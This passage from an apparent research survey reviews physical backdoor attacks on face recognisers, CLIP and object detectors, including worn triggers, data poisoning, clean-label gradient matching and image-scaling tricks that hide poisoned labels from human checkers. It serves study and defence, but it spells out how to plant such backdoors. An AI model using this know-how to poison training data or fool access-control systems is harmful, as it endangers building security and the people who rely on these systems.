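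These rates are far higher than the 5% that Xue and colleagues got with a forehead square under complex conditions, without transformations in training. The flips, rotations and shifts may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the photographs were easier. Wenger and colleagues describe them as mostly straight-on, well-lit headshots. They didn't vary distance or angle in measured steps, so their results can't show how far away a wearer can stand, or how far they can turn their head, before the sunglasses stop triggering the backdoor.

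A more serious limitation is that the same ten people appear in the training and test photographs. Wenger and colleagues picked the poisoned training images at random and tested on the rest, so one picture of a volunteer in a bandana could have been used for training and a nearly identical one for testing. The classifier may have learned what each of these ten people looks like in a bandana, rather than learning to respond to a bandana on anyone.

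This matters at the office door because an intruder's face would normally be absent from the training data. Chen and colleagues tested such people, and the results were much less consistent. The near-perfect rates are better evidence about an employee who wants to pass as a colleague with more access, since a contractor could have photographed that employee wearing the trigger.

*Supplementary Materials for "Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World"* describes a small follow-up test using new videos of volunteers wearing the bandana, filmed in a different setting with a different phone. A standard face detector cropped the faces from the videos, and the backdoored classifier labelled 95% of them as the target. Near-duplicate photographs therefore can't account for the bandana's success, although the wearers were still people from the training set.

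### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were about the same size as the tattoos, so Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings' position caused the poor results. They drew class activation maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most influence a classifier's answer. With the earring backdoor, the important regions were mainly on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings, so the classifier made little use of the area where the earrings hung.

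They then used editing software to place an earring at various distances and angles from the centre of the face, and trained three models for each position. Attack success fell as the earring moved outwards. In another test, they moved the earrings to the middle of the face, and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck. The table shows attack success, again with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Trigger | Network | On the face | Off the face |
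|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% (93%) | 86% (63%) |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |
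| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they are off the face. This fits the VGG16 results well, but on DenseNet the off-face sunglasses had a higher attack success rate than the on-face ones, while clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. A more accurate conclusion is that an off-face trigger makes the attack less reliable, easier to notice, or both.

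The training formula from the first section helps explain this. At a poisoning rate of 25%, each non-target volunteer has about three correctly labelled photographs for every one labelled as the target. A network that couldn't detect earrings would do best by naming everyone correctly. Its clean accuracy would stay high, and attack success would be close to the 10% baseline.

According to the supplement, the networks probably associated the attacker's label with other facial features in the poisoned photographs, so the classifier also labeled clean photographs with those features as the target. The errors fit this account, since most of the clean photographs that the earring model misclassified were labeled as the target. Some of the successful attacks with earrings may therefore have depended little on the earrings.

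All three networks were first trained to tell faces apart, and the attack changed only their last two layers. The backdoor could therefore use only the features that the earlier layers already extracted, which probably included little about ears and necks. Earrings might work better as a trigger in a network trained from scratch, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Hats and headbands that set off the backdoor

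If other people's ordinary clothes set off the backdoor, someone may discover it by accident. To measure this risk, Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among the worst. At an office door, the system would soon misidentify various people in hats as person A.

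The sunglasses backdoor was much more precise, but only while the training data included people in ordinary eyeglasses. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. With those three included, the 26 accessories set off the backdoor 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. After the researchers removed the three volunteers and retrained the classifier, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%. The classifier had apparently learned from the correctly labelled people in eyeglasses that eyewear alone didn't mean "person A".

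Chen and colleagues reported that glasses other than the trigger pair never set off their backdoors. This fits the same explanation, because their training set covered 1,283 people, many of whom probably wore glasses in the videos.

An attacker can reduce false alarms from objects that resemble the trigger by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data. When Wenger and colleagues added photographs of people in five other bandanas, false alarms fell considerably but didn't disappear. This method requires the attacker to supply even more pictures.

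### Attackers with fewer photographs

The main experiment assumes that the attacker can photograph everyone the classifier will recognise. Wenger and colleagues relaxed this by adding their ten volunteers to PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, of whom they used 65. The attacker now controlled only ten of the 75 people's photographs, a quarter of which showed a trigger and had a public figure's name as their label. Attack success on VGG16, averaged over five targets, was:

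| Trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 97% | 99% |
| Dot stickers | 85% | 99% |
| White tape | 68% | 96% |

The attacker doesn't need any photographs of the person the classifier will name, which makes the attack considerably easier. But only the ten volunteers were photographed with the trigger, so the test doesn't show whether one of the public figures, or a stranger, could get the same result by wearing the sunglasses.

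Adding more people did little to reduce the effectiveness of the better triggers. In the supplement's tests with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and bandana still worked more than 95% of the time.

Because an attacker may be unable to photograph anybody wearing the trigger, Wenger and colleagues tried inserting the sunglasses and the bandana digitally. They photographed each object against a blank background, cut it out and pasted it onto clean photographs of the volunteers. They trained classifiers on these edited photographs at poisoning rates of up to 40%, then tested them on photographs of people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones.

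Pasting the trigger onto existing photographs greatly reduces the work, because an attacker with a folder of staff portraits and an image editor could make all the poisoned images in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues, however, found that they also needed some real photographs. They had pasted the glasses on faintly and then tested people who were absent from training, whereas Wenger and colleagues pasted the objects at full strength onto the same ten people who later wore them. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and testing fully visible pasted triggers on people absent from training would help to separate them.

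### Blur, noise and compression

Security cameras usually take worse pictures than a researcher's phone. To imitate this lower quality, Wenger and colleagues digitally degraded their test photographs, leaving the training images and the backdoored classifiers unchanged. They applied Gaussian blur with a width of up to 40 pixels (on photographs 224 pixels wide), random noise and increasingly heavy JPEG compression.

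The sunglasses and bandana remained effective even when damage to the images noticeably lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs. With some of the smaller triggers, attack success fell along with clean accuracy. A large patch of dark or coloured material probably survives blurring better than the fine details that distinguish two faces, so a poor camera might help the attacker.

A classifier that can no longer recognise anyone still has to output some name, and a backdoored one may tend to choose the target, as Pasquini and Böhme's age-estimation model did. To rule this out here, a tester would need to count how often badly blurred photographs *without* the trigger also produce the target's name, because a fall in overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

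### Smiles, eyebrows and make-up

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tries facial expressions as triggers because border officers can ask a traveller to take off sunglasses or a bandana. Unlike an accessory, an expression cannot be confiscated, and its shape varies from face to face.

They used photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures with labels for each person's identity and expression. The poisoned images showed people with the chosen expression, all labelled as one target, and training adapted an existing image classifier. The results at two poisoning rates were:

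| Expression | Attack success, 33% poisoned | Attack success, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 70% | 90% |
| Raised eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |

Clean accuracy was 94% to 96%, except with raised eyebrows, where it was 86% or 87%. Each attack success rate comes from ten photographs, so a single photograph accounts for the apparent fall with narrowed eyes. The poisoning rates are also very high, because no person in CelebA has more than 35 photographs and only some of those show the right expression. The results show at most that a classifier can learn a smile as a trigger, and they are too rough to rank the expressions.

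Accidental activation would be a much bigger problem with smiles than with bandanas. The attacker in *FaceHack* trains the classifier to recognise people from expressionless faces and to label every smiling face as the target. The clean accuracy figures exclude smiling faces, so they look good even though any ordinary smile is meant to activate the backdoor. At a real border gate, a few smiling travellers could expose the backdoor because the system would identify them all as the same person.

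Sarkar and colleagues also tested filters from FaceApp, a phone app that can make people in photographs look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. With 15% poisoning, the filters worked as triggers on 68 to 95% of images. They are digital triggers, suited to profile pictures on a website rather than a live camera. An attacker might be able to train a model with the app's artificial smile and then trigger the backdoor with a real one, as with digitally inserted sunglasses, but Sarkar and colleagues left that to future work.

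Make-up can also serve as a trigger and is harder to remove than glasses. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes MakeupAttack, in which subtle make-up on images of the attacker trains a face recogniser to identify the attacker as somebody else. Unlike a smile, an unusual make-up pattern is unlikely to appear by chance.

### Stickers on ordinary objects

Faces are a special case because a face recogniser relies mainly on a small, predictable part of the picture. To test whether physical triggers also work on other objects, Wenger and colleagues put a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds, such as mugs, laptops and running shoes. For each kind, they took 40 photographs with the sticker and used 120 clean pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. Once the poisoning rate passed about 5%, attack success and clean accuracy both settled at around 90%.

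The clean and poisoned pictures differed in more than the sticker. The clean ones came from ImageNet, while the researchers took the poisoned ones in their own surroundings. A classifier could have achieved much the same result by learning to recognise those surroundings or the look of the researchers' photographs. In the face experiments, researchers avoided this problem by photographing the same volunteers with and without triggers.

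In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a more general kind of model that learns from pictures with captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest.

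Liang and colleagues used a small pattern resembling a QR code as the trigger, since people are used to seeing such codes on posters and packaging. They put it at random positions in 1,500 of 500,000 training pictures (0.3%) and inserted a phrase about a banana into the caption of each. They kept the rest of the caption so that the text still partly matched the picture. They also optimised the pattern and added terms to the training loss, so the full attack requires control of training.

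The attack worked 99.99% of the time with the trigger in the image file, and 65% of the time in a physical test that introduced printing errors, different camera angles and partly covered objects. Four earlier attacks had digital success rates of 89 to 99%, but physical rates of only 0 to 18%. One of them, the same team's previous method, BadCLIP, fell from 99% to zero.

The drop from 99.99% to 65% doesn't isolate the effect of printing and photographing the trigger. Clean accuracy was about 59% in the digital test and 75% in the physical one, so the pictures or the choice of classes must also have differed. Because Liang and colleagues optimised the pattern, it might also fool an untampered CLIP model to some extent, as an adversarial patch would. Their physical comparison didn't include an untampered model, so it doesn't show how much of the 65% came from the backdoor.

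### Face systems without a fixed list of people

CLIP's method of comparing embeddings is also how many face-recognition systems work. The classifiers in this section choose from a fixed list of names, and the operator has to retrain them when a new person joins. It is usually more practical to train one network, the feature extractor, on a large collection of faces and then use it for people it has never seen. The system stores an embedding e for each new employee. When somebody stands at the door, it computes the embedding f(x) of the camera image and accepts the person if the two are similar enough:

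$$\frac{f(x) \cdot e}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert e\rVert} \ge t$$

The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The operator chooses the threshold t. With a higher threshold, the system admits fewer impostors but turns away more employees.

This makes the attack from the office example harder. The feature extractor has no output for person A, who probably wasn't in its training data. Suppose an attacker poisons that data by labelling everyone in the sunglasses as one celebrity. The embeddings of people wearing them would move towards the celebrity's, but the door would open only if an employee's stored embedding happened to be close to the celebrity's.

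An accomplice could get around this by enrolling while wearing the sunglasses. The stored embedding would then be close to that of anyone else who wore them. The attacker could also design a backdoor for matching in general. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) cites earlier research on a "master key", a backdoor that attackers plant in the feature extractor during training and activate with a specific trigger.

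The same paper calls poisoning the training data for such attacks "far from feasible", since attackers often know little about the system they face. This objection is strong when an attacker wants to break into a particular building whose supplier keeps its models private, but weaker when the attacker publishes a pretrained feature extractor and doesn't have to know in advance who will use it.

Before it compares embeddings, a complete system also has to find the face, crop and straighten the picture, and often check that a live person is present rather than a photograph or a mask. Any of these steps could spoil a trigger, for instance if the crop removes a bandana worn high on the forehead. Of the experiments on worn triggers above, only the bandana video test included a separate face detector, and it still ended with a ten-name classifier. Sunglasses on a real face might pass a liveness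 check more easily than a mask, but testing a classifier alone can't confirm that, even if the attack success rate is high.

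## Triggers found in existing image collections or added by image generators

A physical backdoor study needs pictures of one object with many different classes, so that the model connects the attacker's label with the object and not with a class it appears beside. Wenger and colleagues knew of no such public collection when they began their face experiments, so they took 3,205 photographs themselves. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that this took months. Because the photographs show volunteers' faces, the researchers kept them on a secure server for their own use, so other teams can't rerun the experiments on the same data.

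Larger studies would need far more pictures. In *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, Yang, La and colleagues (2023) calculate that poisoning 5% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures would take 65,000 photographs. At 30 seconds each, that is about 540 hours. Pictures of people or animals also require approval from an ethics board. An attacker might need only a much lower poisoning rate, but a researcher comparing several rates needs enough pictures for the highest one.

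### Searching public collections

Wenger and colleagues realised that existing image collections might already contain suitable pictures. For example, photographs labelled "guitar" often show a guitarist in jeans. An attacker can make jeans a trigger by changing the label on every such photograph to "horse" and leaving the other guitar pictures unchanged, without taking or editing any photographs.

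They searched two collections. Open Images has about 1.7 million pictures, with human-checked labels for the objects in each. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so they used software to add the rest. They then drew a graph, a network of points and connecting lines, in which each point is a class of object. The weight of the line between classes i and j is:

$$w_{ij} = \text{the number of pictures that contain both } i \text{ and } j$$

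A good trigger object appears often with each of many classes. To find such objects, the researchers ranked the graph's points by several standard measures of how central each one is. The simplest, degree, counts a point's connections. Another, betweenness, counts how often a point lies on the shortest route between two others.

The next step is to choose which classes to poison. If guitars and motorcycles often appeared together, a classifier might connect the attacker's label with motorcycles instead of jeans. Wenger and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set S of the trigger's neighbours that rarely appear with one another:

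$$w_{ij} < 15 \quad \text{for every two classes } i, j \text{ in } S$$

Finding the largest such set exactly can take impractically long in a big graph, so they used an approximate method. They kept only sets with at least five classes, each with at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. They also rejected triggers such as "human hand" and "woman", which would set off the backdoor by accident too often. These are some of the sets they found:

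| Collection | Trigger | Some of the classes it can poison |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Jeans | Moped, gas mask, Siberian husky, photocopier |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | Tiger, wallaby, Arctic fox, pickup truck |
| ImageNet | Doormat | Loafer, beagle, golden retriever, guinea pig |
| Open Images | Wheel | Train, airplane, wheelchair, ambulance |
| Open Images | Jeans | Guitar, motorcycle, umbrella, horse |
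| Open Images | Chair | Book, lamp, tent, Christmas tree |

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the three Open Images triggers had an average attack success rate of 68%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for classifiers without a backdoor. When Wenger and colleagues skipped the step that separates the classes, attack success fell to 63% and clean accuracy fell to 58%, so that step mainly improves clean accuracy.

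They describe these models as "behaviorally equivalent" to ones trained on hand-made data, which seems generous. Their earlier smiley-sticker classifier had an attack success rate of 84% and a clean accuracy of 89% at the same poisoning rate. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since jeans vary in appearance more than a bright sticker does, and the sticker classifier only had to recognise nine kinds of everyday object.

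A bigger problem is that the trigger comes with its usual surroundings. Jeans in a picture usually have a person in them, so the classifier may have learned to respond to people, which Wenger and colleagues tried to exclude as a trigger. Similarly, a tiger behind a chain-link fence is probably in a zoo. Heat maps highlighted the trigger in about 57% of poisoned pictures, which suggests that the object itself often mattered, but not always. The test pictures came from the same collections, so they had the same kinds of surroundings. A better test would use photographs of the trigger in an unusual setting, such as an empty pair of jeans hung over a photocopier.

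The method also depends on complete labels. If the jeans in some guitar pictures are unlabeled, those pictures go into the clean set with the label "guitar" and train the classifier to ignore the trigger.

This method would suit an attacker who is contracted to label images and can't add any. But a fifth of the labels would be wrong, so anyone who checked a few dozen images would probably notice.

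### Adding a trigger to existing pictures

An image generator can put the trigger wherever the researcher wants it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, call their method VSSC, after the four properties in the title. The trigger is a visible, meaningful object that looks different in each picture and fits the scene. The method has three steps:

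1. A language model such as GPT-4 receives the names of the classes and suggests common objects that would look natural with them. The attacker tries each suggestion on a sample of pictures and drops any object that the generator can't insert properly at least half the time.
2. An image generator adds the chosen object to each picture, with a size, position and lighting that suit the scene.
3. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks that the object is there and matches the background. If it isn't or doesn't, the generator tries again, and after several failures the attacker discards the picture.

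The attacker then gives the edited pictures the target label. The victim runs the training, so a contractor who supplies data could carry out the attack.

Wang and colleagues tested VSSC on 15 breeds of dog and 11 kinds of food. They first used generated test images, then took 100 photographs of each real trigger in a scene. Attack success for one classifier, ResNet-18, was:

| Trigger | Generated images, 5% poisoned | Real photographs, 5% poisoned | Real photographs, 30% poisoned |
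|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 96% | 65% | 89% |
| Harness (dogs) | 90% | 61% | 83% |
| Nuts (food) | 94% | 60% | 81% |
| Strawberry (food) | 91% | 62% | 83% |

They also printed some generated images and photographed the prints. The flower worked on 98% of these and the nuts on 93%, while a standard *BadNets* pattern worked on 0% and 7% respectively. The percentages suggest that they tested only 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures. But printing and photographing a generated flower did little to weaken the trigger, so the fall to 65% with real flowers probably has more to do with differences between generated and real flowers, or between the scenes, than with the camera.

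With another classifier, VGG19, the nuts and strawberry triggers worked on 75% and 72% of real photographs at 20% poisoning, and both worked on 100% at 30% poisoning. The 100% rates look suspiciously high. Wang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy alongside these rates, so the classifier may have been labeling almost every meal "bread", the target label.

VSSC transferred better to real objects in tests on an object detector, YOLOv4. A lemon or beach ball anywhere in the picture was meant to make the detector either miss every object or label every object "aeroplane". At 10% poisoning, the triggers hid 96 to 98% of objects in generated images and 98 to 99% in real photographs. The aeroplane attack worked on 81 to 85% of objects in generated images and 70 to 74% in real ones. In the real photographs used to test the hiding attack, the detector's mean average precision was still 14 to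 23%. That measure usually includes boxes with low confidence, so a system with a lower detection threshold might find some of the hidden objects.

Wang and colleagues also attacked a face system that compares embeddings, and tested it on people who weren't in its training data. With 1% of the training pictures poisoned, a bandana made the system match the wearer to the target person in 99% of tests with generated images and 92% of tests with real ones. For green glasses, the rates were 91% and 81%. These rates may need to be compared with a high baseline, because two much weaker attacks scored 48 to 49% in the digital test. The target was in the training data, so the tests didn't cover targets who enrolled later, such as new employees.

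### Which objects a generator can add

Some objects are hard to insert. When Wang and colleagues tried to poison 10% of the dog pictures with a food bag, the checking step accepted so few images that the real rate was under 1%. Collections with very different classes are also difficult because an object that suits one class may not suit another, as with a collar on a lorry. The attacker can poison only the animal pictures, or choose an object such as a red flower and accept that it looks odd on some vehicles.

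In tests with real objects, triggers added by a generator worked better than pasted ones, and newer generators did better than older ones. In the earlier face experiments, however, pasted sunglasses worked about as well as real ones, perhaps because glasses always go in the same place on a face.

Wang and colleagues tested whether people can spot the edits by showing 40 volunteers ten pictures with a generated harness and ten with a real one. The volunteers were wrong 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. But someone checking training data also sees the labels, and could notice that a beagle in a harness is labeled "Maltese dog", however convincing the picture is.

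### Generating whole pictures

Yang and colleagues built on VSSC, but their program uses the pictures as well as the class names to choose the trigger. They asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, to suggest five objects that would suit each picture. They recommend objects that LLaVA suggests for 10 to 50% of pictures, since a rarer object would look out of place and a more common one would set off the backdoor too often. They chose books this way, and also tried a tennis ball that they picked themselves.

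They made the poisoned images either by editing existing photographs or by generating complete pictures from a text description. The second method is for an attacker who has no photographs and wants to publish an artificial data set as bait. In both cases, a program that predicts how people would rate a picture removed the least convincing results. Some of the remaining pictures lacked the trigger or the main object, or had unnatural parts.

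The classifier had to recognise dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, and the target label was "dog". Yang and colleagues photographed real examples with seven phones and a compact camera, including 606 pictures with a tennis ball. At 10% poisoning, the results were:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy, original test | Clean accuracy, real photographs | Attack success, synthetic images | Attack success, real photographs |
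|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | Edited | 95% | 79% | 80% | 82% |
| Book | Edited | 93% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| Tennis ball | Generated | Over 99% | 58% | 88% | 92% |
| Book | Generated | Over 99% | 61% | 97% | 58% |

Real tennis balls worked at least as well as synthetic ones, but real books did worse. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that nearly all tennis balls look alike, while books vary in colour and thickness. Generated pictures also tended to show a large trigger in the foreground, which may be why the tennis ball worked better in them than in edited photographs.

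The rates for real photographs probably overstate the attack's success. Of the 606 tennis ball pictures, 164 show dogs, which a classifier without a backdoor should also label "dog", and the published percentages are consistent with a count that includes these pictures. If the classifier labelled every dog correctly, the 82% for edited pictures would fall to about 75% when only the other four classes are counted.

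The classifiers trained on generated pictures mislabelled about four in ten ordinary photographs. If they labelled many of those photographs "dog", the mistakes would also have raised the attack success rate.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues apply the generative approach to person re-identification, in which a system matches pedestrians across cameras. They use an image generator to add realistic bags and hats to existing pictures of pedestrians. They aim to let someone with a real bag or hat evade tracking or pass as another person.

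### Comparing the three ways to build the data

| Method | Cost | Realism | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing | Months for a few thousand pictures, plus consent | Real objects and light, but few people and places | The real object works in similar conditions |
| Searching collections | Mostly computing time | Real, varied scenes that the researcher can't control | The model responds to the object or to what usually surrounds it |
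| Generating, tested on generated images | Mostly computing time | Almost any object, with occasional errors | The model responds to the generator's version of the object |
| Generating, tested on photographs | Computing time and a few hundred photographs | Synthetic in training, real in testing | An attacker could plant the backdoor without photographing the trigger |

Generating the training images and photographing the test scenes probably gives most researchers the best results for their effort. Photographing each test scene twice, with and without the trigger, would be better still, because any change in the model's answer would then be hard to attribute to the background. Existing collections don't contain such pairs, and they also raise the question of consent, since the people in jeans never agreed to take part in a backdoor study.

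Of the data described here, the sets from existing collections are the easiest to obtain. UChicago SAND Lab's *Natural Backdoor Datasets* links to free code for building them from ImageNet or Open Images, and the release includes some ready-made samples. Users can also start from a trigger or class of their choice. A set rebuilt from Open Images may differ slightly from the original, because about 20,000 of its pictures had gone offline by 2022. Researchers can recreate Yang and colleagues' approach with ImageNet and freely available models, but the generator will produce different pictures, and researchers who can't get the original test photographs will need to take their own.

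## Experiments in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels

Most of the triggers described so far, such as sunglasses, bandanas and tennis balls, relied on mislabelled training images, which a human checker can spot. In the main experiment by Wenger and colleagues, a quarter of the photographs had the wrong name, so a checker who looked at ten at random would have had a 94% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* that the mislabelled images also share a visible feature, such as the same sunglasses, so an inspector can easily find and remove them.

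Wrong labels are harder to find when the poisoning rate is low. If 20 out of 14,000 images have wrong labels, someone who checks 500 at random has only about an even chance of finding one. But an attacker who has to mislabel dozens of images in a set of a few hundred staff portraits is likely to get caught.

### Why a correct label teaches a weaker link

The simplest clean-label attack on the office door would be to photograph person A in the sunglasses and label the pictures "person A", which a checker would have no reason to reject. But the classifier can already recognise person A's face, so its loss on these pictures is low whether or not it uses the sunglasses. When pictures of other people in the sunglasses are wrongly labelled "person A", the classifier can lower its loss only by using the sunglasses.

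Dao and colleagues tested the simple attack on a face classifier for ten volunteers. They picked five random pairs of volunteers, with one person in each pair wearing the sunglasses at test time and the other serving as the target. The attack never worked for four of the pairs, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the target's pictures.

In the fifth pair, the attack worked 35% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate and 82% at 10%. Even with no added photographs, the classifier mistook the wearer for the target 26% of the time. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target's own eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses, so the classifier had already learned to associate eyewear with that person. When they removed the training photographs that most resembled the trigger, the success rate fell sharply. An attacker could deliberately choose a target whose eyewear resembles the trigger.

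### Altering the target's photographs

The main attack that Dao and colleagues developed doesn't show the trigger in training at all. Their example is an employee who wants a face recogniser to take him for the chief executive. He can alter a few of the executive's training photographs but not their labels, and he has photographs of himself in the sunglasses. Their most effective method, gradient matching, goes roughly like this:

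1. The attacker trains his own copy of the victim's network.
2. He calculates how the weights would have to change for the copy to label his sunglasses photographs as the executive. This direction of change is the attack gradient.
3. He calculates how the weights would change if the copy trained on the executive's photographs with their correct labels.
4. He adjusts the pixels in the executive's photographs, by no more than a set amount each, until the two changes point in nearly the same direction.

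In symbols, he looks for the pixel changes δ that solve:

$$\min_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}}(\delta) \cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)\rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{attack}}\rVert}$$

Here $g_{\text{attack}}$ is the gradient from step 2, $g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)$ is the gradient from step 3 after the changes, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The fraction is a cosine similarity, which face-matching systems also use to compare embeddings. When it is close to 1, training on the altered photographs changes the weights in much the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of the employee would, but a checker sees only pictures of the executive, slightly altered and correctly named.

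To test this, Dao and colleagues collected 21,238 photographs of the ten volunteers, nine men and one woman. Of these, 3,344 show no trigger, 9,790 show one of seven facial accessories, and the other 8,104 are for measuring accidental activation of the backdoor. The classifier was a ResNet50 already trained to recognise other faces.

They give the poisoning rate as a share of the target's photographs, so their 10% is only about 1% of the whole training set, or some 30 pictures. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the table shows attack success with the sunglasses for changes of up to 8 or 16:

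| Wearer and target | Unaltered photographs of the target in sunglasses, 10% | Changes up to 8, 10% | Changes up to 16, 5% | Changes up to 16, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 82% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 and 0 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 99% |
| 4 and 3 | 0% | 49% | 96% | 99% |
| 6 and 8 | 0% | 22% | 98% | 98% |
| 9 and 5 | 0% | 51% | 96% | 98% |

These are averages of ten runs, and clean accuracy stayed above 99%. The size of the pixel changes mattered more than the number of altered photographs. This is a problem for the attacker, because larger changes are easier to see. Dao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a term to the optimisation that smooths the changes, since unsmoothed ones tend to look like fine grain on a face.

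Two other methods did much worse. One made the network's internal features for the target's photographs resemble those for the wearer in sunglasses, and its success rate never exceeded 31% outside the unusual pair. The other simulated a couple of training steps in advance and never worked on those four pairs.

The trigger also made a big difference. Dao and colleagues repeated the test on a classifier for 46 kinds of mammal, where a tennis ball beside a cat was meant to make it report a different animal. With 10% of the target animal's pictures altered by up to 16, gradient matching worked between 10% (mongoose) and 36% (tapir) of the time. They attribute the lower success rates to the tennis ball leaving the cat in full view, whereas sunglasses cover the eyes and part of the nose, which a face recogniser relies on. The two tests also used different networks and numbers of classes, so the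 object may not account for the whole gap.

### Who sets off the backdoor

The attacker designs the pixel changes around photographs of one wearer, so the changes contain information about his face as well as the sunglasses. Dao and colleagues intend this, so that only one employee can trigger the backdoor with the sunglasses and a colleague who buys the same pair doesn't reveal it.

In practice, Dao and colleagues found that other objects, and other people wearing the trigger, could also make the classifier predict the target, which they describe as a key limitation of the attack. To reduce this problem, they added "repel" terms to the optimisation, which penalise changes that make the classifier respond to the wrong people. To use these terms, an attacker needs photographs of other people with the trigger, which makes the attack harder to prepare in secret.

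The wearer must therefore be one of the people the classifier is trained to recognize, and he must supply photographs of himself, which an employee can easily do.

The same group enlarged the test in a later paper, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026). The face set now has 12,675 trigger-free photographs of 100 people, although still only ten of those people also appear with a trigger. Data distillation compresses a large training set into a few images that have nearly the same effect when a network is trained on them. Here, the large set is the mislabelled photographs that the attacker can't risk handing over, and the few images are the altered ones with correct labels.

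The victim's training will never exactly match the attacker's simulation of it, because the image order and settings such as the learning rate differ. The attacker therefore repeatedly retrains his copy of the model on the latest altered images and averages the results over several networks.

Dao and colleagues report that the new version even works better than mislabelling in hard physical conditions. They argue that mislabelled images lead a network to memorise one fixed pattern, which suits a digital trigger but not an object whose size, position and lighting vary. This may be true when an attacker has few photographs or very similar ones. But Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoor also worked in new videos, so a network can learn to recognise a varying object from mislabelled images too.

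### Showing the checker one picture and the detector another

Checking the labels for an object detector means comparing every box with the picture. *TransCAB* (2022), earlier called MACAB, describes poisoned images whose boxes all look correct to a person but don't match what the detector sees in training. The attack exploits the way training software shrinks each photograph to the detector's input size, often 416 by 416 pixels.

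A common resizing method calculates each pixel of the small picture from at most four pixels of the large one. If the large picture is five times as wide and five times as high, each small pixel stands for 25 large ones, and at least 21 of those have no effect. An attacker can change only the pixels that the method uses. The changes are hard to see in the large picture because they are spread thinly through it, but the small picture is made entirely from the changed pixels.

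The researchers used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear as the trigger. To make a poisoned image for cloaking, they photographed someone in the shirt and shrank the photograph to the detector's input size. They then used an editing tool to remove the wearer from a large copy and fill the gap with background. Finally, they hid the small picture in the large one by solving:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \text{scale}(S + \Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

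S is the large picture without the wearer, T is the small one with the wearer, and Δ is the change to S. The function "scale" is the victim's resizing method. The solution is the smallest change that makes every pixel of the shrunken picture match T to within ε. When S was five times the input size, the hidden wearer was nearly invisible, but at three times, faint traces were visible up close. Each image took about 30 minutes to compute on a personal computer.

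Before resizing, the checker sees, for example, a bicycle and a bystander, each with a correct box. After resizing, those boxes still fit, but the image also shows a person in a bear shirt with no box, so the detector learns to treat that person as background. For misclassification, the attacker adds a dining table to the image the checker sees, in the place where the wearer will appear, and draws a correct box around it. After resizing, the box labelled "dining table" surrounds the person in the shirt.

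The labels look correct to a human checker, but the detector still trains on incorrect labels, which is probably why this attack needs so few images and no optimised features.

The two pictures had to be otherwise identical. When the researchers hid the wearer in unrelated photographs, cloaking still worked, but the detector also missed bystanders and bicycles near the wearer because their bounding boxes no longer matched any objects. The misclassification success rate fell to almost zero.

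### How well the hidden T-shirt worked

The training set was PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 14,041 labelled photographs. For the tests, the researchers filmed 16 videos, 10,798 frames in all, indoors and outdoors and with changes in light, distance and angle. The table shows how often the backdoored detectors failed to find the person in the blue shirt:

| Detector | Input size in pixels | Poisoned images | Cloaking success |
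|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 416 × 416 | 20 | 92% |
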